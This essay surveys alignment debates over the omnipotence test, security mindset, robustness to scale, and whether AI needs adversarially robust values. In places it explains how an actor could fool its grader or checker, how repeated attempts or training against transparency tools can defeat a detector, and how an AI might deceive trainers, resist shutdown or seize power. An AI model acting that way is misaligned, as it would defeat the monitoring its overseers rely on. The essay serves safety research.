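Yudkowsky has sketched what a designer would have to show. The designer would accept that a network with some parameter settings would work out how to kill the programmers, but would show that training can only reach a region of settings with certain properties, and that no network in that region would work this out. He admits that the sketch still relies too much on wording about what the designers want to happen, rather than on neutral statements of fact. It also leaves the properties unspecified, labelled only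 "P".

The test also can't confirm that a design is safe, although finding a disastrous option does show that the design fails. People apply the test by imagining what an AI would do with unlimited options, and they can imagine only some of them, so they may miss a disastrous one.

### The case from computer security

Yudkowsky's broader case for designing this way comes from computer security. In MIRI's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security expert named Coral describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make the program misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program might find one in an afternoon. By Yudkowsky's measure, finding one takes more than 7,600 bits of optimisation.

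Coral insists that the important thing is the optimisation, whether or not anyone has hostile intentions. This answers the objection that a well-designed AI is not an attacker. Even if nobody wants to break anything, a search for high scores can reach strange states that random use never would, as AlphaEvolve's did. Soares similarly argues that an intelligent search could find and chain together a dozen flaws in a program that are each harmless in normal use.

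The dialogue distinguishes two ways of dealing with this. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines attacks and blocks them, for example by hiding the password file and then encrypting it. A programmer with a full security mindset is bothered by having to assume that nobody can read the file, and so stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The computer can check a password by hashing it and comparing the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the file still can't log in, so the system's safety depends on one fewer assumption.

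Security experts also take small failures seriously for what they reveal. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole. Even when nothing is stolen, a crash proves that some code does not behave as its developers believed. This reasoning applies best to unexpected failures. A designer who correctly predicts that an all-powerful broom would flood the world has learned something about the broom's goal, but may still understand the code correctly.

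The security comparison also counts against the strictest version of the test, since no password system is safe from an attacker who knows everything, including the password. Coral's own example of good reasoning uses bounds. She assumes that each password has at least 50 bits of entropy, or about 10¹⁵ equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. She supports the second figure with three smaller assumptions: one guess per second on each connection, fewer than 300,000 connections, and an attack lasting less than a month. That allows just under 800 billion guesses, so the attacker's chance of success is below one in a thousand. Her argument depends on this assumption about the attacker's power, but it is a good assumption because it is explicit, has a margin and rests partly on a limit that the system enforces, the one-second wait between guesses.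 The other two figures are beliefs about the attacker, but she can examine each one separately.

Yudkowsky would reply by falling back on the non-adversarial principle because, according to Arbital, we can't obtain security that stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants. But in that case, computer security gives us a much better reason to demand that a safe design rely on fewer assumptions than to demand that it rely on none.

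A system designed to rely on fewer assumptions takes longer to build and has fewer features. In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral says that a secure version of a new kind of system takes at least 50 per cent longer to build or two years longer, whichever is less. She calls even this estimate very optimistic. She says OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what the popular operating system Ubuntu does, because OpenBSD's developers could not check that much code. She agrees that fixing bugs as they appear is the right choice for software that destroys nothing important when it fails.

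A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* who had worked in fraud prevention doubted that the stricter approach is always right, even where money is involved. Firms lose a known amount to fraud every year and accept it as a small cost. They would be ruined by losses a hundred times larger, but consider such losses unlikely. Firms can take this approach because they see the losses every year and survive them, and neither would be true of a first and final catastrophe.

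### How selection magnifies small errors

In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, gave a more mathematical reason for demanding precision. An outcome too rare to worry about becomes the usual result once something selects for it. A number drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003 per cent chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant gives 0.006 per cent, which also counts numbers below −4.) The chance that the largest of many draws exceeds 4 is about 27 per cent for 10,000 draws, 96 per cent for 100,000, and nearly 100 per cent for a million.

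Garrabrant's other example shows how a tiny error in the target can decide the outcome. Draw numbers evenly from between 0 and 1, and keep the one furthest from 0.499. The winner is always either the smallest or the largest number drawn. The top of the range is slightly further from 0.499 than the bottom is, by 0.002, so the largest number has a small advantage. For n draws, the chance that it wins works out as:

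chance that the largest number wins = 1 − ½ × 0.998ⁿ

If the target moves to 0.501, the advantage passes to the smallest number, and the two chances swap.

| Numbers drawn | Largest wins, target 0.499 | Largest wins, target 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 100 | 59% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

The designer's choice of target hardly matters with ten draws, but with 10,000 the two targets give opposite results. Testing a system under weak optimisation could therefore miss an error that determines the result under strong optimisation.

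The same arithmetic can also justify tolerating some error. The formula gives the precision required for a given number of draws, so a designer who knew that the system would never make more than ten could safely ignore an error of 0.002. The required precision grows with the strength of the search, but it must be perfect only if that strength has no known limit.

Garrabrant calls certainty that an AI will be safe "an impossibly high standard", and instead wants the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam engines and rockets. He opens with a case where an unproven guess is good enough. The number 82,000 uses only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody has proved that no larger number does the same in bases 2 to 6, but a rough calculation makes one extremely unlikely, and a search up to 2,000 digits found none. Garrabrant would rather bet the world on there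 being no such number than accept a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. One reader objected that this example undercuts his point, since even a superintelligence could not make such a number exist. The reader is right that optimisation cannot affect guesses about fixed facts, but a guess that a search will overlook an option becomes less reliable as the search improves.

### Robustness to scale

Earlier the same year, Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018) had made the demand more flexible. A proposal for an AI is robust to scale if it keeps working, or at least fails gracefully, when the AI's capabilities change. He distinguished three kinds of change.

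Robustness to scaling up means that safety does not depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant's check for this is to imagine that the AI really did maximise whatever it is optimising for, which is close to the omnipotence test. A design can fail if its designers expect the AI to do a task in a particular way, but it becomes clever enough to find a new way that is disastrous. It can also fail if they add restrictions so that the best way to reach the goal has a side effect people like, because a stronger AI may find a way around the restrictions that doesn't produce the side effect.

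Robustness to scaling down means safety does not depend on the AI being capable enough. Garrabrant imagines an AI that predicts what people would approve of and acts only on those predictions. If its predictions are perfect, it does only what they would accept. If they are slightly wrong, and the system stacks many predicted people on top of one another, the errors can multiply until the system is optimising for something close to random.

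This example shows a gap in the omnipotence test, which checks safety only at unlimited strength. The AI that predicts people might pass because an omniscient version would predict them perfectly, but a real version with ordinary errors could be dangerous. A designer who wants safety at every strength also has to check limited strengths, since a real AI will always operate at one of them.

Alignment researchers later applied the question of scaling down to their own plans. Some had argued that if people could read everything that happens inside a network, they could catch every dangerous plan before the network acted, so alignment reduces to reading networks. This argument works only if people can read nearly everything. Tools that are good but less complete might miss a dangerous plan, which is a reason to pursue other approaches as well.

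A system is robust to relative scale if its safety does not depend on its parts being about equally capable. In Garrabrant's example, one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester gets much better and the checker does not, the suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. The omnipotence test can also miss this problem, because it gives the whole AI unlimited knowledge, and an all-knowing checker would not be fooled. A commenter on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* thought large unnoticed gaps between parts were unlikely, and said that designers can state fairly precisely how big a gap is safe. Another replied that the system should measure the gap and suspend itself if one part gets too far ahead.

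Garrabrant wrote that he becomes very worried about any plan that is not strongly robust to scale. He thought AI was still near the start of a steep rise in capability, so he expected stronger versions to arrive, perhaps quickly. But he called robustness very difficult to achieve, and conceded that people may have to depend on systems without much of it and "be careful not to push them too far". He wanted them at least to realise it if they were doing this. They would then need to know how far they could safely push the AI, so their safety would depend on an estimate of its strength.

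## The case for robustness only to the optimisation actually applied

Engineers routinely design for an estimated load. The designers of a lift work out the heaviest load it will carry, add a margin, and fit a sensor that stops the car if too many people get in. They don't design it to survive an infinite load. The best argument against the omnipotence test is that AI should be treated the same way. On this view, a design should be safe at every strength of optimisation it will actually face, with a margin and some means of noticing when the margin is running out. Making it safe beyond that point would take time and effort that could do more good elsewhere.

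Most people who argue this accept the non-adversarial principle and agree that nobody should build an AI that looks for ways to hurt its operators. They object to requiring a design to be safe under conditions it will never operate under.

### When one part outgrows another

The exchange about gaps between an AI's parts, beneath Arbital's page on the omnipotence test, was an early version of this dispute. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, apparently started it (another participant calls him Paul). He asked whether the test required an AI made of many interacting parts, or a world with many AIs, to be safe even if one part or one AI became omniscient and the others did not. He thought this would be nice to have but ambitious. He also doubted that huge gaps would open up unnoticed, since the AIs by then designing new AIs would be looking out for them.

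Such gaps can matter a great deal. MIRI describes a simple agent in which one part forms beliefs about the world and another acts, using those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the belief-forming part, it may find fooling that part easier than changing the world. A belief-forming part that is too strong could also cause trouble.

Christiano considered the objection that if a design fails at some large gap, nobody should trust the real gap to be small enough. He did not find this compelling where designers can say fairly precisely which gaps are small enough. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that the test does require safety in the lopsided case, with the AI limiting the stronger part or suspending itself, and asked what mechanism would otherwise keep the AI safe. A third person pointed out that Christiano had called the lopsided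 AI unlikely but had never said it was safe.

The two positions are closer than they seem. A detector that stops the AI when one part gets "too far ahead" needs a threshold, and whoever sets it has to know roughly where the weaker part stops being a reliable check. Christiano was relying on the same knowledge. Yudkowsky's version adds a rule that the AI stops if that estimate turns out to be wrong. If the detector works and is easy to add, there is little reason to leave it out. The disagreement matters only where nobody can build a detector they trust, or where the gap opens faster than the detector can react.

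Commenters on Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* discussed the same question. One was ambivalent about robustness to relative scale, because designers can often measure how capable the parts are and have good theoretical reasons to expect the gap between them to stay small. This commenter's own scheme needed only something like the assumption that one more training update does not make a model much better, which looks very safe. Another commenter replied that a single model might be trained on both sides of an asymmetric game, such as writing plans and finding flaws in them, and might improve faster on one side. Comparing the model before and after an update would then reveal little about the gap between its two skills. The first commenter accepted that these are the interesting cases, and that such a weak assumption is rarely enough for them.

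Another reader, drawing on the study of complex systems, was wary even of designs that look robust, because properties that seem independent of scale usually hold over only some orders of magnitude. This warning applies to both camps, since someone who believes a design is safe at any strength of optimisation has probably checked it over only a limited range too.

### Whether designers can simply avoid an adversary

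In late 2019 Ben Pace, who helps to run the forum LessWrong, argued that making an AI more useful does not make it more secure. He compared such an AI to a prison whose staff put the inmates to work. If the staff watch office block 17 and punish plotting there, they will get good work out of that block, but the inmates will dig their tunnel from block 18. Similarly, tools that show people part of what an AI is computing could help them get better work from it without stopping any part of it that was working against them. That part would become more capable as the whole AI did, and the AI's designers would need to become security experts above all.

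Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that designers facing a powerful adversary need security, but said they could decline to build the adversary. He preferred to build an AI that tries to do what people want. If that proved impossible, people could keep AI from becoming too powerful, or not build it at all. He thought trying to hold off a hostile and far more powerful AI should be the last resort, and found it strange to start by assuming one.

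Shah did expect any plan for powerful AI to need some security thinking. A team hoping to catch harmful searches as they arise must be very confident in its detector. However, he argued that nothing is trying to beat the detector at that stage. The danger is that it misses a harmful search by chance, after which the team faces a real adversary and the mistake is hard to correct. The detector therefore needs a very low failure rate, but it doesn't need to withstand an adversary.

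A detector that works very well when an adversary gets one attempt to evade it can work poorly when the adversary gets many. To use made-up numbers, suppose a harmful search arises in one training run in 100, and the detector misses one in 10,000 of these searches. An undetected adversary then appears about once in a million runs. But if an adversary can keep trying new disguises against the same detector, it has a 63 per cent chance of getting through within 10,000 independent attempts.

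However, as Shah himself pointed out, training can supply the 10,000 attempts even if no one is hostile. If developers use their transparency tools during training, they select for models whose bad reasoning the tools can't detect. So his argument about failure rates works best for a detector that developers keep out of training and use only as a check. Even then, they must not keep retraining until a model passes.

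Shah also thought that an AI built around an explicit, simple goal would fail long before it reached human intelligence, because it would keep breaking common-sense rules. A successful AI would have to learn those rules somehow, and might be best described as uncertain about its goal. Extreme and bizarre outcomes are good for only a few possible goals, so an uncertain AI would tend to avoid them. It would probably also learn caution from people, along with simple facts such as that humans do not want to die.

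Uncertainty is a plausible reason why an AI might be less extreme than the broom in *Fantasia*, but it is less convincing as a guarantee, because the AI has to be uncertain about the right things. In *Corrigibility*, an AI that studies opiates is uncertain about what satisfies people, but its trouble comes from an instruction it does not doubt.

Finally, Shah hoped that AI would fail in less than catastrophic ways first. People would see it take a path they had not imagined, and would consider that path from then on. He would still prefer them to think of it beforehand.

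### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid building an adversary just as much as Shah did. Arbital says the winning move against an adversary is not to play. Bensinger describes the security mindset as mainly a way to avoid creating an adversary by accident, and secondarily as a fallback in case one appears. The danger starts with powerful search, and hostility may follow if things go badly.

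Bensinger described Yudkowsky's view as being that avoiding powerful adversaries is an enormous constraint and requires "balancing on a knife's edge between disaster and irrelevance". An AI limited enough to be obviously safe might be useless, and a useful one might turn out to be much stronger than anyone intended. Bensinger added that even if Yudkowsky suspected that avoiding an adversary was easy, he would not want safety to depend on it being easy.

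Shah answered that he had never thought MIRI was planning to fight an adversary. Both men wanted to avoid creating a powerful adversary, and both thought extra robustness was worth having if it had no downside. They still disagreed about how often people who try to avoid an adversary will produce one anyway, whether smaller failures will come first as a warning, and how much longer the more robust design would take.

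Shah said that his whole argument assumed continuous progress, and that he would be much less optimistic if convinced that AI would improve in a sudden jump. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky expects jumps, but his argument depends more on how capable AI becomes and how fast. In an interview with Sam Harris, Yudkowsky said that even a year would be a very short time for AI to scale up. So progress could be continuous, as Shah assumed, and still be too fast for anybody to learn from early failures.

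A rough formula shows how the two concerns fit together. If strength doubles at a steady rate, then:

time to learn = doubling time × log₂(strength at which failure is fatal ÷ strength at which failures first show)

Suppose failures first appear at one-eighth of the fatal strength. People then have three years to learn from them if strength doubles every year, but only three months if it doubles every month, although the curve is just as smooth. The formula simplifies by treating strength as a single number, and it assumes that the early failures have the same cause as the fatal one. If their causes differ, people could fix all the early failures and still be unprepared for the fatal one.

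Pope has defended the view that AI will progress gradually. Yudkowsky often points to Go, where AI went from matching professionals to beating every human within a few years. Pope replies that a general training method could probably produce a superhuman list-sorting model in about a second, and nobody would conclude much from that. Competence across a wide range of tasks improves much more smoothly than narrow skills, which can arrive suddenly. Unlike scientific research, Go also has a simple rule for who has won, so a program can play against itself without human help.

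*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) likewise expects no discrete "AGI moment" (artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work), but draws a less comfortable conclusion. If progress is continuous, there will be no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert-level research by itself and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents, so people can't count on an AI scientist to solve safety in between. The post instead recommends defence in depth, which means using many imperfect safeguards rather than relying on one brilliant idea.

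### The cost of waiting

Shah objected to stronger robustness partly because he thought it would take much more time and effort to develop an approach that stays safe even if people accidentally end up with far more optimisation than they intended. Whether there is enough time for this is an empirical question. Building AI sooner might also reduce other threats to humanity's survival, in which case the added safety might not be worth the delay.

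Shah also doubted that everybody would wait. He thought the world might agree not to build AGI if the general view was that it would probably kill everyone. He did not expect such an agreement if the evidence suggested that a design would work and the only worry was that it might fail under more optimisation than planned. A careful project could then spend years perfecting its design while somebody else released a worse one. In a December 2022 discussion with Christiano, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture gave a race to the bottom among developers as one of his reasons for pessimism.

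The trade-off can be put into numbers. One design is ready now and is safe up to a stated strength, but there is some chance p that it will exceed that strength and cause a disaster. Another is safe at any strength but will take d more years. While people wait, there is a risk r each year of a disaster from some other source, such as a rival's AI. If the early design works, it changes that yearly risk to s. The chance of reaching the end of the d years safely is (1 − r)ᵈ if everyone waits, and (1 − p)(1 − s)ᵈ if the early design goes ahead. Going ahead is therefore the safer choice only if:

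p < 1 − ((1 − r)/(1 − s))ᵈ

With an outside risk of 2 per cent a year, the largest acceptable chance of failure is:

| Delay for the safer design | Early AI removes the outside risk | Early AI halves it | Early AI leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 5 years | 9.6% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 10 years | 18.3% | 9.7% | 0% |

The figures are invented. They assume that the later design never fails, which favours waiting, and that all disasters are equally bad. They also leave out the ordinary benefits of having AI sooner. Still, they show that a long wait for the safer design can justify a risk that would be reckless if that design were only months away.

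The last column matters most. If the early AI does nothing to reduce danger from other sources, no risk of failure is worth taking on safety grounds, however long the better design takes. Shah's argument therefore holds only if an AI can be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to make the world safer, which is a separate dispute.

### Whether a safe AI can be strong enough to help

In a debate with Yudkowsky in late 2021, Shah said that many approaches do not solve the alignment problem but do raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. For example, if an AI only writes plans and people carry them out, a plan that caused extinction would have to be so complicated that the people following it did not realise where it was leading. Shah thought there was a real chance that measures like this would keep working up to the level of intelligence needed for a "pivotal act",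 Yudkowsky's term for an action big enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI.

Perhaps the clearest argument for limited robustness is that a measure that fails against a superintelligence can still be good enough, if it fails only above the level of optimisation people need.

Yudkowsky thought there was no room between the two levels. In his view, an AI that does alignment research well enough to matter is dangerous because of how powerful that work is, whatever method it uses. He suspected that optimists avoid noticing this by staying vague about what the AI does. They picture it handing over designs for microscopic machines when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is.

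In Shah's examples, one AI might examine another neural network and attach readable labels to its parts, or rewrite the network as computer code that people could follow. Another might search for inputs that would make a system behave badly, so that its developers could train on them or use them as a test. Yudkowsky's own list included ideas of this kind, but he thought better tools would mostly give people stronger evidence that an AI was planning to kill them, without a way to stop it. He challenged weaker proposals by arguing that if help with literature reviews could save the world, people should already be spending $50 million on paying humans to do them.

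Developers train an AI on what Yudkowsky called "weak-safe" tasks, where it is too weak to do damage or to fool the people judging its answers. The tasks that could save the world are powerful and dangerous, and differ from the training tasks in ways that no training example covers. He expected the AI's planning skill to carry over to these tasks, but not its willingness to accept correction.

Shah agreed that nothing guaranteed a good result, but saw no strong reason to expect a bad one. He pointed out that nobody would accept the argument that a system trained to drive only blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky granted that skills can transfer to very different settings, since humans evolved on the savannah and can work in space. He expected accepting correction to be the exception, partly because MIRI's attempts to describe an agent that does so kept conflicting with coherent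 planning.

Those failed attempts are evidence about one way of designing agents, and they do not settle what training will produce. But Yudkowsky's point exposes a weakness in the comparison with a lift. Engineers can load a lift with more weight than it will ever carry, with nobody inside. AI developers can run simulations, but they can't test the most important case by giving an AI a real opportunity to seize power and then repairing the design if it takes it.

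### Pope's objection to the security comparison

In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that computer security is a poor model for most alignment work. If a security product blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers will study it, and soon it will block almost none. A method that gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time does not decay like this, because training does not adapt to defeat the method. Pope therefore considered such a method close to a full solution.

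A training method with a 1 per cent failure rate would still need other safeguards, because somebody who used it to train 100 systems would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one bad one. Pope suggests training several models and having them check one another. If three models failed independently, the chance that at least two were bad would be about 0.03 per cent. But models that share training data and methods will probably also share some faults, so the real figure could be much closer to 1 per cent.

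Pope also denies that good values must survive every possible input. He thinks that enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone behave badly, yet people don't conclude that everybody has bad values. He judges values by whether a person moves towards such situations or away from them. Determined users can trick ChatGPT, but it does not steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it break its own rules. Pope thinks an AI that knows its weaknesses and tries to avoid attacks is much easier to achieve than an AI with no weaknesses.

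Pope also complained that alignment researchers, unlike security experts, usually can't tell when they have broken something. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training AIs to value human happiness, which they would learn to recognise in faces and voices. Yudkowsky predicted that such an AI would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubted that Hibbard's scheme would work, but he did not think Yudkowsky had broken it. The prediction assumes that training on a reward produces something that maximises the reward, which is one of the points in dispute. The same criticism applies to the omnipotence test whenever people use it on a trained network.

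Critics replied that AI is built to be intelligent, so the threat could come from inside the system. Pope answered that the mathematical laws governing training do not think or respond to what researchers do. A misaligned AI would do both, and he agreed that people would need a security mindset once they had made one. But he argued that the mere possibility of such an AI does not mean today's researchers are already working against one.

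One critic accepted most of this, including that training is neutral, but argued that training searches through possible programs for one that scores well and may find an adversary. The critic thought most combinations of training data and scoring rule would miss the narrow target of an aligned AI, so designers need the security mindset when they choose them. Pope thought the target was larger, citing research on the language model RoBERTa, which at first learned shortcuts from a small set of examples but began to learn the proper linguistic rule after more preliminary training on text.

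This exchange ends in nearly the same place as the one between Shah and Bensinger. Pope is right that a failure rate means something different when nobody is exploiting the failures. But his argument applies better to building an AI than to using it, and it depends on how often training goes wrong, which neither side could show. RoBERTa's progress with grammar is encouraging, but it is far from being evidence about an AI that could gain by deceiving its trainers.

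### How exact an AI's motives have to be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since made the case for limited robustness more carefully, in an essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. The book argues that current training methods will produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives, and that such AIs would be fatal once they became superintelligent. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the drives will be strange, but doubts that this is enough to doom everyone.

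Carlsmith grants that some AIs would need exactly the right motives. If an AI pursues long-term goals with extreme force and accepts no correction, a small error in its goals could leave a future with almost nothing of value. But he wants people to build a different kind of AI, one that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to go rogue, such as chances to resist shutdown or seize power. Such an AI has to behave well only in the situations it will actually face, which its developers can partly choose, and not on every conceivable input or at every level of capability.

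Carlsmith illustrates this with an AI that values "schmonesty", a trait that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The difference might never matter, just as two people can disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be dishonest and still both be trustworthy at work. It would matter if it led the AI to seize power in a situation the AI actually meets, but strange motives alone don't imply that.

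Carlsmith also compares recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with producing the most cat-like image possible. Current image models find the first task fairly easy, even though their methods are unlike ours and carefully altered pictures can fool them. The second requires a much more accurate concept of a cat, because a search would push the concept to its extreme and magnify any error in it. Carlsmith thinks a rule against lying is more like the first task, since an honest person rules out dishonest acts and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest act available.

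Carlsmith's account of what makes an AI go rogue also helps explain why the omnipotence test is so strict. Whether an AI goes rogue depends on how much it wants the power, how content it is with its best legitimate option, how averse it is to the methods required, and how much it fears failing. An omnipotent AI can't fail, so fear of failure doesn't restrain it. It also has so many routes to power that some are bound to avoid whatever methods it dislikes. Even a slight desire for power could then be decisive. A real AI of moderate ability has fewer routes and might get caught, so its other motives could outweigh the same slight desire. Carlsmith accordingly wants developers to restrict an AI's options as well as shape its motives.

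In the material that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that today's AIs may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would meet them constantly, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith considers this plausible but avoidable. Developers could increase an AI's intelligence only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at its new level before giving it any. The AI would still at some point face its first real opportunity to go rogue, but the change need not be so drastic. He cares most about AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes could help make their successors safe.

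Carlsmith calls relying on AIs with strange motives "an extremely scary situation". Such an AI might behave well in training in order to mislead its developers, and its motives make its behaviour harder to predict. He wants people to use the early ones to find a better way of building the later ones. Even so, he points out that writers have argued that human values are fragile under extreme optimisation without making a similar case about correction. They would have to show that slightly changing an AI's rules for accepting correction, without affecting its behaviour in training, would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power.

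Yudkowsky has said that the book puts less weight on near misses because current methods are too crude to get that close. He expects training to get parts of an AI's goal roughly right on familiar cases, but he expects the outcome that scores highest on those parts outside those cases to be nothing like what people hoped for. This argument is about maximising, and Carlsmith would reply that a rule used as a filter is not being maximised.

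The reply only partly works, because a filter can come under pressure from whatever is choosing among the options it lets through. A planner might consider a million ways to make money, of which 100,000 are dishonest. A filter that wrongly passes one dishonest plan in 10,000 lets through ten. If dishonesty pays better, the planner will choose one of those ten, even though the filter blocked 99.99 per cent of the dishonest plans. Carlsmith considers this problem, which alignment researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbour", one of the two biggest obstacles to his approach. It is worst for a planner that generates plans without regard to honesty and checks them afterwards. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has argued that an agent that valued honesty would have no reason to plan like that.

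## The case that an agent need not search for flaws in its own values

Turner thinks planners exploit the gaps in their own filters because of how the planners are designed, and that other designs can avoid the problem. He argued this in three posts in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker.

Turner was criticising a common design in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only aim is to get the highest score. In his main example, people want an AI to make diamonds, so the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. Any grader makes mistakes, and some plans will get far higher scores than they should because of them. Researchers call these plans adversarial inputs. A capable actor will search for them, since a plan the grader overrates by enough will outscore every plan it scores accurately.

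Checking a plan is usually easier than writing one, but Turner argued that this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader works and writes its plans to exploit it. He was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter than the actor.

The goal seems to make little difference to whether an actor fools its grader. Turner expected a superintelligent actor that could choose any real-world plan to fool the grader even when the goal was as simple as planting flowers or petting dogs. He concluded that the difficulty comes from the arrangement of actor and grader rather than from the complexity of human values.

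One reader objected that this argument was too broad, because a grader that gives 1 point for chewing gum on a chair in one exact way, and 0 for everything else, leaves nothing to exploit. Turner accepted this and narrowed his claim to cases where people want a plan they could not have specified themselves. The narrower claim still covers most of the reasons for building such an agent.

### Wanting a thing and wanting a high score for it

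Turner compared two ways a mother might change a son who misbehaves at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first the results look the same. But the boy who cares about ratings studies his mother, and notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep her son near the gym. So he works a little less and spends more time there. When he becomes much smarter, he discovers that writing certain scribbles on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, would earn a rating of 10 million instead of 8 or 9. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to write the scribbles, because doing so isn't hard work.

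The distinction is about what an agent is trying to achieve when it plans. Designers can still use a grader in training, because an agent rewarded for touching diamonds may come to want diamonds rather than rewards. The agent can also compare options. Turner might think of five ways to spend the day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. He would have a problem only if his one goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. A plan worded to hypnotise him into giving it the highest rating would then serve his goal better than any real outing.

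An agent can look for plans that would mislead a grader without tampering with a physical one. If its goal were to find the plan that Albert Einstein would have rated most highly after some thought, it would look for plans that would have misled him, even though he is dead.

So far Turner agrees with Yudkowsky. He quotes the non-adversarial principle, with its example of a toaster that has a small refrigerator inside it, and says an actor and a grader work against each other in the same way. An agent that compares every possible plan and takes the highest-scoring one also breaks the principle, because its designers have to protect its scoring from plans its own search finds.

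To pass the omnipotence test, a maximiser would need a grader with no exploitable errors. Turner grants that such graders may exist in theory, but thinks people won't find one and should not try. His follow-up, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He would rather build an agent that never runs the kind of search that requires such a grader.

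### Values that direct the search

Turner's alternative relies on shard theory, which he developed with Pope. In this theory, a value is a collection of learned habits that influence decisions in particular circumstances. Someone who values sweets might reach for one on seeing it, plan a trip to the shop when hungry, and salivate at the word. If one of these habits disappears, the person still likes sweets. Similarly, two students will probably both do well at school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other slightly more about learning.

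Turner also argues that an agent that can think about its own thinking will use its values to decide what to think about. Suppose an AI wants diamonds and knows that its judgement has weak points. It could simulate a hostile superintelligence that would persuade it that the simulation was producing lots of diamonds. But it can predict that running the simulation would produce no diamonds, so it looks for better ways of making them. An agent that wants a high score has no reason to avoid the simulation, because being fooled would give it one.

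Vivek Hebbar suggested a more exact version in a comment. Suppose U is what the agent ultimately cares about, and E is the evaluation it can carry out, which only approximates U. The agent uses E to judge the plan "search very widely and do whatever E rates highest". It can predict that such a search would find plans that score well on E and badly on U, so it gives the plan a low rating. Turner liked the comment, but he does not believe that people have a hidden U in addition to their ordinary habits. Without U, it is harder to say what the agent's evaluation could be wrong about.

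Arbital tried to simplify the diamond problem by assuming an agent that does not reason about its own reasoning. Turner thinks this assumption may make the problem unsolvable, because it removes the ability that would protect the agent from its own search.

The kind of agent Turner describes can still make mistakes. One correspondent imagined the hard-working boy reading popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said the boy would not be looking for ways to fool himself.

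That difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because an agent that chooses the highest-rated plan tends to choose an overrated one even if it isn't looking for one. If every estimate contains some random error, the highest estimate will tend to be one that its error has inflated, and the inflation tends to grow as the agent compares more plans. This effect is called the optimiser's curse. Turner replies that the curse varies in severity. Someone choosing between three research projects may pick the wrong one, but the mistake probably won't be fatal, and a sensible agent would avoid the searches most likely to mislead it. His defence therefore depends on how widely the agent searches and where its plans come from.

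Charles Foster pointed out that if values work only in some circumstances, people may train an AI to care about something in one setting and then find that the value has no influence in another setting where they need it.

### Diamonds and liemonds

In 2023 a LessWrong user asked why a powerful AI's safety should have to withstand an attack if nobody is attacking it. One commenter answered that the agent's own planner would do the attacking. An agent's value function estimates how good an outcome would be. The planner looks for plans that the value function rates highly, and errors in the value function can produce very high ratings. The commenter then argued at length with a defender of Turner's view.

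They discussed an AI that values diamonds but, because its training was imperfect, also values "liemonds", fakes that are much easier to make. It could make far more liemonds than diamonds, so the best liemond plan scores many times higher than the best diamond plan. The sceptic imagined the AI choosing between simulating other superintelligences, researching diamonds and researching liemonds. As Turner would expect, it rejects the simulation because the simulated superintelligences might hack it. But it then chooses to research liemonds, which is an excellent plan by its own values.

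The defender saw no reason why the AI would think of liemonds. It got its rewards for making diamonds, so it learned to pursue diamonds and to use methods that had produced them. If it wants more, it might study geology or ask a jeweller, and these enquiries lead to real diamonds. Making liemonds takes a different process, so the AI will not make them by accident. It would have a reason to look for them only if it were trying to get the highest possible number from its value function, and the defender denied that it would be.

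The sceptic thought this underestimated a clever AI, arguing that if it can think of making money by opening a printing shop, it can also think of printing counterfeit notes. The sceptic compared it to a person who values saving lives and decides to help freeze people's heads so that computers can run their minds later. Everyone this person has ever seen saved had a body and genes. A mind with no genes is an absurd loophole by the standard of evolution, but the person sees it as a promising way to save lives.

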